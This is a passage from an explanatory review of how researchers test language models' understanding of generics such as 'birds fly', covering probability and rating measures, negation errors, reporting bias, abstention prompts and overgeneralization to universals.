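- a deer, which shares many of its properties in the norms
- a giraffe, whose name occurs in similar contexts
- a bat, which they picked at random.

A model that encodes only that zebras are large animals with hooves could easily reject the bat but would have trouble with the horse. These controls need an accurate answer key even more than other tests do, because a similar animal is more likely to have a property that is missing from its entry in the norms.

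A model may also have read "robins can fly" many times and simply repeat it, so Misra and colleagues wrote items with invented names, such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The model has to connect the wug to robins before it can use its knowledge of robins. The researchers rotated four invented words in case one had misleading associations. They also tried a different set of words because "wug" is familiar from psychology experiments.

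People should still check the finished items. Two annotators looked at 300 sentences from MGen, and 87 percent of their labels were "generic". They agreed on 82 percent of the sentences, so even which sentences belong in a test is not entirely clear. For *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, two annotators reviewed 557 of the wider categories used to ask about cue validity, such as "a toy" for "dolls wear dresses", and agreed on only 394. A third person settled the rest without knowing that the first two had disagreed.

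### Four ways to ask

The most direct method is to compare the log-probability of the same property after two different kinds:

log P(can bark | a dog) and log P(can bark | a cat)

The model should give "can bark" a higher probability after "dog" than after "cat". The phrase is the same in both cases, so its frequency doesn't affect the comparison. The frequencies of "dog" and "cat" don't affect it either, because the model is given those words and only the property is scored. This is better than comparing "penguins swim" with "penguins fly", where the frequency of the verbs can affect the result. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

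Yes-or-no questions work with any model that can follow instructions and are easy to mark. But a model that always answers "yes" will get every true generic right, so the test needs plenty of false ones. A one-word answer also doesn't show how close the model was to choosing the other answer.

Rating scales allow for degrees of acceptance. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* gave models the same scale from −3 to +3 that Ryu's volunteers had used and asked them to reply with only the number. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can get a finer measure. Suppose a model gives the answer 2 a probability of 0.6 and the answer 3 a probability of 0.4. It will normally write 2, but its expected rating is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the correlation between written and expected ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99,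 depending on the model and the question. The written number is usually, but not always, a good guide to the probabilities behind it.

Free text is closest to how people use these models. An answer can include an exception or a remark that the question is ambiguous, which a number can't. But someone has to interpret the answer, and two markers may disagree about whether "birds generally fly, though not all do" counts as accepting the generic.

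### Probabilities against answers

These methods can give different results for the same model. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that probabilities can reveal knowledge that doesn't show up when a model answers questions about a sentence. Kauf and colleagues used both methods to test whether models could tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. Log-probabilities were more reliable in both base and instruction-tuned models, while direct questions without examples gave inconsistent and often poor results. Instruction tuning usually left the probabilities about as sensitive to plausibility as before, though it sometimes made them less so.

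The result was reversed for generics. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* compared three measures with the average human ratings of Ryu's 84 sentences, using the same six models.

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Model's written rating | 0.51 to 0.84 |
| Average log-probability of the property, given the kind | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| Log-probability of the sentence, adjusted for length and word frequency | 0.29 to 0.43 |

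The written ratings came out ahead in every model, though only slightly in one of them (0.51 against 0.44).

The studies don't really contradict each other. Kauf and colleagues used minimal pairs, so the effects of the shared words cancel out. The 84 generics differ in both subject and property, so these effects don't cancel. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* also gives this as the likely explanation. How often people write such statements probably matters more here than the length or rarity of the words.

 

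The adjusted measure corrects for length and word frequency, but it did worse than the unadjusted one in all six models. It also scores the whole sentence rather than just the property, so the two measures differ in more than the correction. The written ratings had a further advantage because the models answered the same question as the volunteers, on the same scale.

The probabilities still carry some information about generics. In sentences that describe a feature, all six models gave higher probability to properties with higher cue validity. Testers should therefore use probabilities when they can build minimal pairs, and ask for ratings when they need to compare unrelated generics.

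### Putting "all", "most" and "some" before a generic

*Generics are puzzling* avoids the problem of unrelated sentences by comparing each generic with altered versions of itself. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues put "all", "most" or "some" in front and measured how well a model could then predict the property. Their score is the average surprisal of the property's tokens:

H(s) = −(1/n) × [log P(t₁ | earlier words) + … + log P(tₙ | earlier words)]

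Here t₁ to tₙ are the n tokens after the verb. The version with the lowest score fits best. For "tigers have stripes", with made-up probabilities and "stripes" as a single token, the calculation looks like this.

| Words before "stripes" | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers have | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| All tigers have | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Most tigers have | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Some tigers have | 0.10 | 2.30 |

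"All" fits best in this example. The property is the same in every row, so its frequency can't explain the differences.

The researchers first checked the method on sentences whose quantifier they knew. They removed the quantifier and looked at which one fitted best in three Mistral models. For each type of sentence in ConGen, the original quantifier was the most common result. For the generics, they then left out the version without a quantifier and looked at which quantifier fitted best. "All" and "most" each fitted best about 40 percent of the time, and "some" about 18 percent. They concluded that almost one in five generics expresses a weak generalization, one that holds for only a minority of the kind.

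That conclusion depends on treating the best-fitting quantifier as a measure of prevalence, and there is some support for doing so. When *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* repeated the test on other models, the generics that best fitted "all" nearly always had the highest average prevalence, and those that best fitted "some" had the lowest. "Some" fitted best for 19 to 27 percent of ConGen's generics, close to the original figure. However, the bare version fitted best only 2 to 24 percent of the time. This may be because the models saw each sentence on its own. In the original study, adding about 20 tokens of preceding text made the bare version fit best more often for generics, while adding text from unrelated documents didn't help.

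The results for individual sentences give more reason for doubt. "Some" was the best fit for "Ocean currents carry water over long distances", although carrying water is what ocean currents do. The average may follow prevalence even though many individual results don't, which makes the estimate of one in five unreliable.

Wording also affected the results when the same study tested stereotypes. Negative stereotypes about real groups mostly fitted "all", while positive ones mostly fitted "most". "All" was also the most common result for negative sentences about invented groups, such as "craguils are murderers". Because these groups don't exist, the result can't reflect how many of their members fit the description. It may arise because people who write such things about a group tend to write "all".

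### From probabilities to meaning

*Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) uses model probabilities to argue that generics don't contain information about quantities, even implicitly. It compares thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences. The probabilities reflected many known facts about the meaning of quantifiers, and they also differed between generics and their quantified counterparts. If the paper's conclusion is right, the many theories that treat Gen as a silent quantifier are wrong.

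The main strength of this argument is that it starts with a test of the method on quantifiers, whose meanings linguists understand fairly well. It also draws on far more sentences than the handful philosophers usually discuss. If "tigers have stripes" meant exactly the same as "most tigers have stripes", the two would probably behave more alike than they do.

But sentences with the same meaning can have different probabilities. "Every tiger has stripes" and "all tigers have stripes" make the same claim, yet people use them in somewhat different contexts. Someone who writes "most birds fly" may be about to mention penguins, and that alone could change which words are likely to follow. The argument would be more convincing if generics differed from quantified sentences by much more than quantified sentences with the same meaning differ from each other.

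A silent quantifier also doesn't have to match any English word. On Cohen's absolute reading, "ducks lay eggs" means that more than half of the ducks that produce young in some way do so by laying eggs. "Most ducks lay eggs" makes a different claim because it also counts drakes. Cohen's theory therefore predicts that the two sentences will behave differently. Model probabilities can be evidence against the idea that a generic is a sentence with "most" left out, but they can't rule out a quantifier like Cohen's.

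Another approach is to look at the conclusions a sentence supports. Following an earlier experiment with people, *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) gives models that process both images and text a statement about "bears", "all bears" or "some bears" and tests what they infer. This comes closer to testing meaning, since two sentences that mean the same thing should support the same conclusions even if one is much rarer in text.

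## When a model must answer and gives the typical property instead

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) that a language model completing the sentence "an animal that cannot fly is a" may write "bird". Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because "dog", "horse" and most other familiar animals would be correct. But the model has to produce something, and "bird" fits the rest of the sentence if "cannot" is ignored.

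### How the typical answer wins

As the model processes the sentence, "animal" and "fly" raise the probability of "bird", because these words often occur near "bird" in the training text. "Cannot" has to lower it again and raise the probability of other animals. The model draws the next word from the resulting probabilities, even if the effect of "cannot" was too weak.

| Sentence to finish | Probability of "bird" | Probability of "dog" | Ratio |
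|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that can fly is a | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 to 1 |
| An animal that cannot fly is a | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 to 1 |

"Cannot" has made "bird" twenty times less likely relative to "dog", but "bird" is still the more likely answer.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 648 pairs of sentences that differed only in a word like "not". Each pair had two possible answers. Six models with publicly available parameters preferred the right answer in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences without negation, but in only 45 to 58 percent of those with it. The models did respond to the negation, which shifted the ratio between the two answers in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which answer they preferred.

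The researchers traced part of the problem to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers of two models, some heads promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Heads in later layers promoted the answer that would have been right without "not". Disabling attention from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy on negated sentences in all six models, for example from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama 3.1. These figures are for whichever starting layer worked best, so they overstate the improvement a little. Accuracy stayed below 70 percent in every model, so the later heads are probably not the only cause.

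### "Birds cannot fly"

Kassner and Schütze (2019) noticed this problem in much older models. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, they compared how five models filled in a missing word in sentences with and without "not" or a similar word. The largest version of BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words, completed "birds can ___" with "fly" at a log-probability of −0.5. For "birds cannot ___", its top answer was still "fly", at −0.3. If these are natural logarithms, the negation raised the probability of "fly" from about 0.61 to 0.74.

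For sentences about everyday knowledge, the top answer stayed the same in 31 percent of pairs for this version of BERT and in 64 percent for the worst model. BERT did get some pairs right, completing "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

Kassner and Schütze point out that the models in this test could not decline to answer. The top answer to a negated sentence was usually a bit less probable than the top answer to the original, but no single probability cutoff separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

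They also trained a version of BERT from scratch on invented facts, half of them negated. It correctly completed about 90 percent of the sentences it had seen, but only 20 percent of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. Labelling a sentence is easier than filling a gap, so the two scores aren't quite comparable, but the result shows that BERT could learn to use "not" when its training required it.

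However, a model doesn't always give the typical property. When Kassner and Schütze put "Talk?" in front of "birds can ___", BERT's top answer became "talk". A nearby word can therefore affect the answer more than a familiar fact does.

### "Few" and "most"

"Few" should work rather like "not". "Few postmen carry mail" is false, and "few postmen carry oil" is true. In 2022, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on 120 phrases like "postmen carry". They made 960 sentences by starting each phrase with one of four quantifiers, two like "most" and two like "few", and ending it with either a typical word like "mail" or an unusual one like "oil". A model passed a "few" item if it gave the unusual word a higher probability than the typical one. Larger models did better with "most" but worse with "few".

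Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities and found almost the same trends for the phrases without any quantifier. The test had mainly measured how strongly models associate postmen with mail. Larger models had learned this association better, which made them look like a rare case of models getting worse as they grow. It was also unfair to expect "oil" in particular, because "fish" would complete "few postmen carry" just as truthfully.

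Gupta's alternative keeps the final word the same and changes the quantifier. "Mail" should be less probable after "few postmen carry" than after "most postmen carry", and the reverse should hold for "oil". The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored best, at about 61 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Because this test only requires the probability to move in the right direction, a score of 61 percent is stronger evidence against a model than a preference for "mail" would be.

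Gupta also compared each quantified phrase with the same phrase without the quantifier. Larger models adjusted better to "few" but worse to "most". The result for "most" is hard to interpret. "Postmen carry mail" is a generic and already suggests that postmen in general do so, so it isn't clear why adding "most" should make "mail" more probable.

People have some of the same trouble. The sentences come from an earlier study of brain responses, and Gupta notes that people also kept favouring the typical word regardless of the quantifier.

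### What newer models do

Newer tests use different sentences, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of BERT or GPT-3. The Mistral models that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested were clearly sensitive to "all", "most" and "some", but their study didn't include "few".

Language models still have this problem with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among the pairs where a model answered the original question correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated one. The rate was 37 percent for Gemma 3 27B, 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

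These rates probably overstate how often models misunderstand "not". People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may have taken the "not" for a typo. Yoon and colleagues used a model to filter out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but they told it not to reject a question just for being unusual.

Still, other evidence suggests that much of the problem is that models respond weakly to "not". Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, as we would expect if "not" has to outweigh the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head normally attends heavily to words like "Spain" that point to the answer. Its attention to those words fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when the model repeated it.

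This matters for generics because models should be especially confident about the typical properties of familiar kinds, so "Birds fly" may be harder to override than an obscure fact.

Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to exaggerate its own response to negation, and more so when its original answer was more confident. On five sets of questions not used in training, the share of answers that changed rose from 47 to 85 percent. The model's average score on general tests barely changed.

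### When text favours the unusual

Reporting bias is people's tendency to write about unusual things and leave out obvious ones. For example, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) mentions that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe". A model that copied these frequencies would rate murder as more common than breathing.

Colour is convenient for studying this because people can say what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often 521 objects come in each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with the predictions of three families of language models. The models' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the frequencies in Google's collection of books, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's answers. They report that "green banana" is more than four times as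 frequent as "yellow banana" in those books.

Paik and colleagues expected models to do worst on objects with one typical colour, since nobody needs to mention that a carrot is orange. The models did, but their average correlation with people's answers was only slightly lower for these objects (0.40) than for objects that can be any colour (0.43), and it varied a lot between objects. The models' closeness to the text is much better evidence of reporting bias than this small difference.

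Those models are small by current standards. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked PaLM and GPT-3 about typical colours and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Reporting bias can affect people too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

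In the negation tests, models give a typical property to an exception, as in "penguins fly." Reporting bias can cause the opposite error, where a model gives an unusual property to the whole kind, as in "bananas are green." Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models gave better estimates than raw text of how plausible common but unspoken things are, but overestimated very rare ones.

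Reporting bias probably helps models with some exceptions. People have a reason to write that penguins can't fly, but little reason to write that penguins breathe. A test that uses only famous exceptions could therefore make a model look better than it is. Tests should also include obscure exceptions and properties too obvious to mention.

### Familiar patterns against the prompt

Familiar associations can also override information that a prompt gives or clearly implies. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby when the purpose is, say, to have the car washed. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but here the car has to be there. Models averaged 40 percent on questions with an unstated physical requirement like this one. *BrainBench* concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it.

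Reasoning in writing before answering doesn't always fix this. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that replace an unusual condition in a problem with a more familiar one and then solve the wrong problem. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that written reasoning lowered the scores of models that had done well on generics without it, and this substitution may be part of the reason.

A more recent study, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), points the other way. It gave models an unusual meaning for a word and asked them to translate a text containing it. With reasoning switched on, the smaller of two Qwen3 models used the supplied meaning in 99 percent of cases, up from 57 percent, and the larger in nearly 100 percent, up from 88 percent.

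But one in five prompts told the models to ignore the supplied meaning. The smaller model used that meaning in 99 percent of all prompts, so it must have used it in more than 90 percent of these too. Reasoning made the Qwen models rely more on the prompt without making them better at following its instructions. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 did better, using the supplied meaning almost every time it should have and never when the prompt told it not to.

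### Why guessing pays

The tests described so far give models no good way to avoid answering, but models also guess when they could say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and score models in ways that reward guessing.

Their argument begins with training on text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Flightlessness is a little less arbitrary, but an obscure flightless bird presents a similar problem, because what a model has learned about birds in general will suggest that it can fly.

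The second part concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer then expects

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points

from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing is always better.

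They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the same guess is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points

so the model should abstain. In general, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of three points, although the paper prints two.

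The argument explains well why models guess birthdays they don't know, but it is less helpful for exceptions to generics, where a wrong answer can have a positive expected score. Suppose a model has learned that the kakapo is a bird but not that it is flightless, and is 95 percent sure that it flies. Even with a threshold of 0.9, where a mistake loses nine points, answering "yes" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. The model is right to guess, given what it has learned, and only more information about kakapos would correct it.

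### Asking with and without a way out

A tester can check whether the pressure to answer caused an error by asking about the same fact twice. The first version requires a "yes" or "no", and the second also lets the model abstain or explain its answer. The possible results for "Can kakapos fly?" would suggest the following.

| Yes or no only | Free to abstain or explain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
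| Yes | No, they are flightless | The model had the information, and the forced format contributed to the error |
| Yes | I don't know | The information is missing or too weak |
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned something false, or is confident because most birds fly |
| No | I don't know | The option to abstain may itself have changed the answer |

If the model answers "yes" both times, supplying the fact in the prompt, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken did with penguins, can help show whether the model lacked it.

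The last row of the table is a concern because models may choose "Unknown" even when they can answer correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) asked three models true-or-false questions about logic with and without "Unknown" as a third option. Adding it lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, including for many questions they had answered correctly without it. Unrelated words in place of "Unknown" had a similar effect, so many of these answers can't have expressed uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" made little difference to multiple-choice questions with four options.

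A tester should therefore include a third version with an irrelevant word as the extra option. Suppose a model wrongly says that 30 flightless birds can fly. When it can answer "I don't know", it does so for 20 of them. If it also chooses "table" for 15 when that is the extra option, only about five of the 20 abstentions are good evidence of uncertainty.

Another solution is to remove the list of options. In a test with pictures, *VisionTrap* (2025) found that GPT-4o declined to answer one type of unanswerable question 89 percent of the time without the list, up from 57 percent with it.

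The wording of the option also matters. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses one instruction for models that are unsure and another for questions with no correct choice. A model needs the first for "Quacky is a duck. Does Quacky lay eggs?", because either yes or no is right but the prompt doesn't settle which. It needs the second for "Do penguins fly by flapping or by gliding?", because it can be quite sure that both answers are wrong.

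Testers should also ask about birds that do fly. If a model answers "I don't know" as often for robins as for kakapos, the fact that kakapos are exceptions does not explain why it abstains.

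## Testing whether a model reads a generic as a universal

Most people know that male ducks don't lay eggs, yet many of them agree that all ducks lay eggs. This mistake of accepting a false universal because the generic is true is called generic overgeneralization. Language models make it too, but the measured rate depends heavily on how testers ask the question.

### How people judge "all ducks lay eggs"

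When Leslie and colleagues measured the effect in 2011, acceptance of false universals depended on the type of property.

| Type of property | Example | Share of trials on which people accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, found in nearly all members | All tigers have stripes | 78% |
| Characteristic, found in one sex only | All ducks lay eggs | 51% |
| Common but not characteristic | All cars have radios | 13% |
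| Dangerous | All sharks attack swimmers | 14% |

People turn true generics into universals mainly when the property is characteristic. Accepting "all tigers have stripes" is a small mistake, since only rare albinos lack them, but accepting "all ducks lay eggs" overlooks every male duck.

In a later experiment, 40 volunteers also judged sentences like "male ducks lay eggs". Those who judged these sentences first accepted universals like "all ducks lay eggs" on 32 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for those who judged the universals first. Some people who accepted a universal had also wrongly accepted the sentence about males. But on 19 percent of trials, people rejected the sentence about males and still accepted the universal.

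Offering a true alternative didn't remove the effect either. Another 40 people said which of two sentences they agreed with more, such as "all ducks lay eggs" and "some ducks don't lay eggs". On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant the universal, the average for sentences of this type was 3.56. Most answers were near the ends of the scale, so the people who preferred the false sentence were usually confident, even though the average was near the middle.

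### Why people accept it

Leslie's explanation is that checking a claim about all ducks takes effort, so people sometimes answer the easier, generic question of whether ducks lay eggs. Studies of children give this some support. In a 2002 study by Michelle Hollander and colleagues, three-year-olds answered questions about whole kinds in the same way whether the question contained "all", "some" or neither. They could still say whether all the crayons were in a box, so they did understand the words. Research cited by Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues (2015) also found that both children and adults tend to misremember quantified statements as generics.

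Ignorance of the exceptions explains only a little of the effect. Leslie and colleagues compared universals whose exceptions nearly everyone knew with universals whose exceptions were less familiar. If ignorance caused the effect, the effect should have been more common in the second group, but the rates were 44 and 38 percent.

Alternatively, people may silently restrict "all" to the relevant cases. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues, in *A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect*, give the example "There was rhubarb pie for dessert. Everyone developed a rash." Here "everyone" means the people who ate the pie. Similarly, "all ducks" could mean all the ducks that might lay eggs, in which case the volunteers made no mistake.

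Leslie and colleagues had tried to rule this out by telling people that there are 431 million ducks in the world. Acceptance fell to 30 percent, so restriction may account for part of the effect. They also asked people to paraphrase the sentences, and only 1.6 percent of the paraphrases mentioned a restricted group such as female ducks. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues aren't convinced, because people who know the population figure can still think only of the ducks that lay eggs. They add that people often use "all" loosely to mean "almost all". This explanation fits tigers but not ducks, since nobody thinks that almost all ducks are female.

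They also doubt that effort is the problem, because the volunteers judged simple sentences with no time limit. In another experiment from 2011, time pressure lowered people's accuracy on sentences like "all dogs have four legs" from 80 to 55 percent, while their accuracy on generics barely changed. This supports the fallback idea, but it can't explain why people with no time limit accepted 78 percent of universals like the one about tigers.

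Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the experimenter describes three white tigers in a zoo and then asks whether "all the tigers have stripes" is true. Someone who relies on the generic "tigers have stripes" should say yes, while someone who takes the claim to be only about the tigers in the zoo should say no. The same test would work on a language model.

### The first results for models

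Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested for overgeneralization in models that predict missing words. They put a gap in front of a generic, as in "___ ducks lay eggs", and checked which quantifiers were among the models' top five predictions. They concluded that models overgeneralize, especially when the property is characteristic of most members of the kind. Giving the models additional knowledge reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

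Allaway and colleagues object that this study counted "some" as evidence of overgeneralization. "Some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that fills the gap with "some" has made no mistake. The objection is right, so the 2022 scores don't measure how often those models preferred a false universal.

### Two tests with exceptions

In 2024, Allaway and colleagues published two tests that count only "all" and "every". Both tests use generics about animals, with exceptions taken from the group's ExempliFI system.

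The main test covers 10,488 generics. The basic prompt is "[blank] birds can fly", followed by the question "What are the 5 best quantifiers to fill in the blank?" A second version asks the same question after a prompt that includes an exception: "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly." Allaway and colleagues ran the second version with three different exceptions for each generic and averaged the results. They asked for five quantifiers because a model tends to repeat itself when asked the same question several times, and they wanted something like the variety a group of people would give.

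The tests covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the smallest chat version of Llama-2, all from 2022 or 2023. Every model produced some universal quantifiers. Adding an exception made these quantifiers less frequent in GPT-3 and GPT-4, but more frequent in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2. In people, thinking about exceptions reduces the tendency to read a generic as a universal.

The other test follows the experiments with people more closely. It uses 1,000 of the generics and leaves out GPT-3, which OpenAI had retired. The model answers "yes" or "no" to four statements, each in a separate prompt:

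- All birds can fly.
- Some birds can fly.
- Birds can fly.
- Penguins cannot fly.

Each response falls into one of four types, depending on the first and last answers. A model that accepts both the universal and the exception has overgeneralized, since it accepts the universal despite having the information about penguins. A model that accepts only the exception is correct. A model that accepts only the universal may lack the information about the exception. Allaway and colleagues label responses that accept neither statement as "other".

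Leslie and colleagues sorted people's answers in the same way, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Overgeneralized | Correct | Ignorant | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, asked about "all" first | 40% | 44% | 10% | 6% |
| People, asked about exceptions first | 19% | 65% | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | about 25% | 71% | about 2% | about 2% |

Allaway and colleagues report that the GPT models answered correctly 71 percent of the time. They also report that ignorance could explain about 7.5 percent of the universals the models accepted, or about 2 percent of all the generics. The models must therefore have accepted about 27 percent of the universals (2 divided by 0.075). Subtracting the 2 percent that ignorance could explain leaves about 25 percent attributable to overgeneralization.

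Llama-2 was correct for only 26 percent of the generics. Another 40 percent of its responses were in the "other" group, and 19 percent weren't recognizable as "yes" or "no". Its low rate of overgeneralization therefore doesn't show that it handles generics well.

The people and the models judged different sentences, so the table can't show which of them overgeneralizes more. The human figures cover only properties that one sex lacks, like laying eggs. Many of the exceptions to the models' sentences were special cases, such as birds with a broken wing. Accepting "all birds can fly" despite an injured bird is a much smaller mistake than accepting "all ducks lay eggs" despite male ducks.

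### What a list of five quantifiers can show

The main test has a serious problem because English has so few common quantifiers that a list of five is likely to include "all" or "every", whatever the model has learned about birds. Suppose a model picks five at random from "all", "every", "most", "many", "some", "several" and "few". Of the 21 possible lists, 20 contain "all" or "every", so the model would appear to overgeneralize 95 percent of the time without using any information about the animal.

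Real models don't pick at random, but the example shows that even a very high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats the universal as true. "Best quantifiers" is also ambiguous, because a model could reasonably list words that fit the sentence grammatically, and "all" does.

A low rate can also be misleading. GPT-4 filled the blanks with 4,077 different words and phrases, including "only female" and "only fertile", while GPT-3.5-Turbo used 1,351. A model that used one of these phrases might otherwise have written "all". Allaway and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the difference between the models.

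Their follow-up gives the best reason to doubt that exceptions make GPT-3.5-Turbo overgeneralize more. They asked direct questions such as "Can all birds fly?", with and without the sentence "Penguins cannot fly" in front. The exception reduced the effect in both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo's increase in the main test therefore seems to come from the request for a list or the wording of the prompt. The effect still increased in Llama-2, but that model said yes to only 10 percent of the plain generics, so we can conclude very little from its answers.

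The main test would also need a control prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the exception, like the one about hoes in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*

Testers can avoid lists by measuring which quantifier best fits a generic, as Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues did in 2024. They suggest that overgeneralization may partly explain why "all" so often fitted best. But "all" is correct for a sentence like "triangles have three sides", so testers would have to check how many of the "all" sentences are false.

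The yes-or-no test is more convincing than the list because it includes a direct question about whether the universal is true and a check on whether the model has the relevant information. But none of its universals were chosen because they are true, so a model that answers no to every question with "all" in it would never overgeneralize and could get a perfect score. Leslie and colleagues included sentences like "all triangles have three sides" for comparison, and tests of models should do the same.

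### Passing a new property on to one bear

*Bears, all bears, and some bears*, from January 2026, first tested whether ten vision-language models understood "all" and "some". In one type of question, the models were told that there were 20 blocks on a table and that 20 of them were red, then asked whether all of them were red. Many did no better than chance on questions like this because they tended to answer no. Only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL were nearly perfect on every type of question.

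The study then tested these two models with an experiment that Susan Gelman and colleagues ran with four-year-olds and adults in 2002. The model learns that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an invented property, such as the T9 hormone. It then sees a picture of a bear and has to say whether this bear has the hormone. In a version without pictures, the question is about "my bear".

Because the property is invented, the model can't rely on facts about bears from its training. The researchers used ten such properties and 100 kinds, half living things and half objects. They included only kinds that both models had recognized in five pictures without confusing them with anything else. With four ways of phrasing the statement, this made 12,000 questions without pictures and 60,000 with them.

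The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, its score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Both models' average scores were highest after "all bears", lower after "bears" and lowest after "some bears". This order held with and without pictures, and it matches the order Gelman and colleagues found in people. Scores were lower for generics about objects than for generics about living things.

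The researchers also looked at the larger model's internal states while it processed the statements alone. In the middle layers, "every bear" produced states similar to those for "all bears", and "a bear is daxable" ("daxable" is an invented word) produced states similar to those for the plain generic. So the model grouped the statements by more than their wording, but the researchers didn't test whether these states caused its answers.

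These results are good evidence that the two Qwen models don't treat a generic as equivalent to a universal when they draw conclusions from it. But the researchers chose these models because they handled "all" and "some" well, so other models may behave differently. The experiment also can't show whether the Qwen models would accept "all ducks lay eggs", because adults put the three kinds of statement in the same order and still accept that sentence about half the time.

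Two other experiments test what models infer from generics, but both are more useful for studying how exceptions affect a conclusion. Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared generic premises with universal ones, and Allaway and colleagues asked whether invented subkinds inherit a property.

### Newer models

The GPT and Llama models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, from October 2026, includes newer models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, but it collected their ratings of generics, not of universals.

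Six smaller models explained their reasoning before rating each generic, and their explanations point to a related mistake. When they rejected a generic, they often objected that it was inaccurate or applied to too many members. That objection is reasonable for "Canadians are right-handed", but a model that rejects "ducks lay eggs" because drakes don't has read the generic as a universal. A test that looks only for false universals would miss this mistake, and would even mark the model correct for rejecting "all ducks lay eggs".

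A test of a current model should therefore ask about at least four statements in separate prompts. The answers below would suggest different problems.

| All ducks lay eggs | Ducks lay eggs | Male ducks lay eggs | All triangles have three sides | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The model distinguishes the generic from the universal |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | It overgeneralizes |
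| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It lacks the information about drakes, or says yes to everything |
| No | No | No | Yes | It reads the generic as a universal and rejects both |
| No | Yes | No | No | It tends to reject any statement with "all" |

One set of answers could be a fluke, so the tester would need to ask about many kinds of animals and objects. Repeating the first question as "Does every single duck, male or female, lay eggs?" would also help. If the model changes its answer to no, it may have been reading "all" loosely or as covering only females, as people perhaps do.

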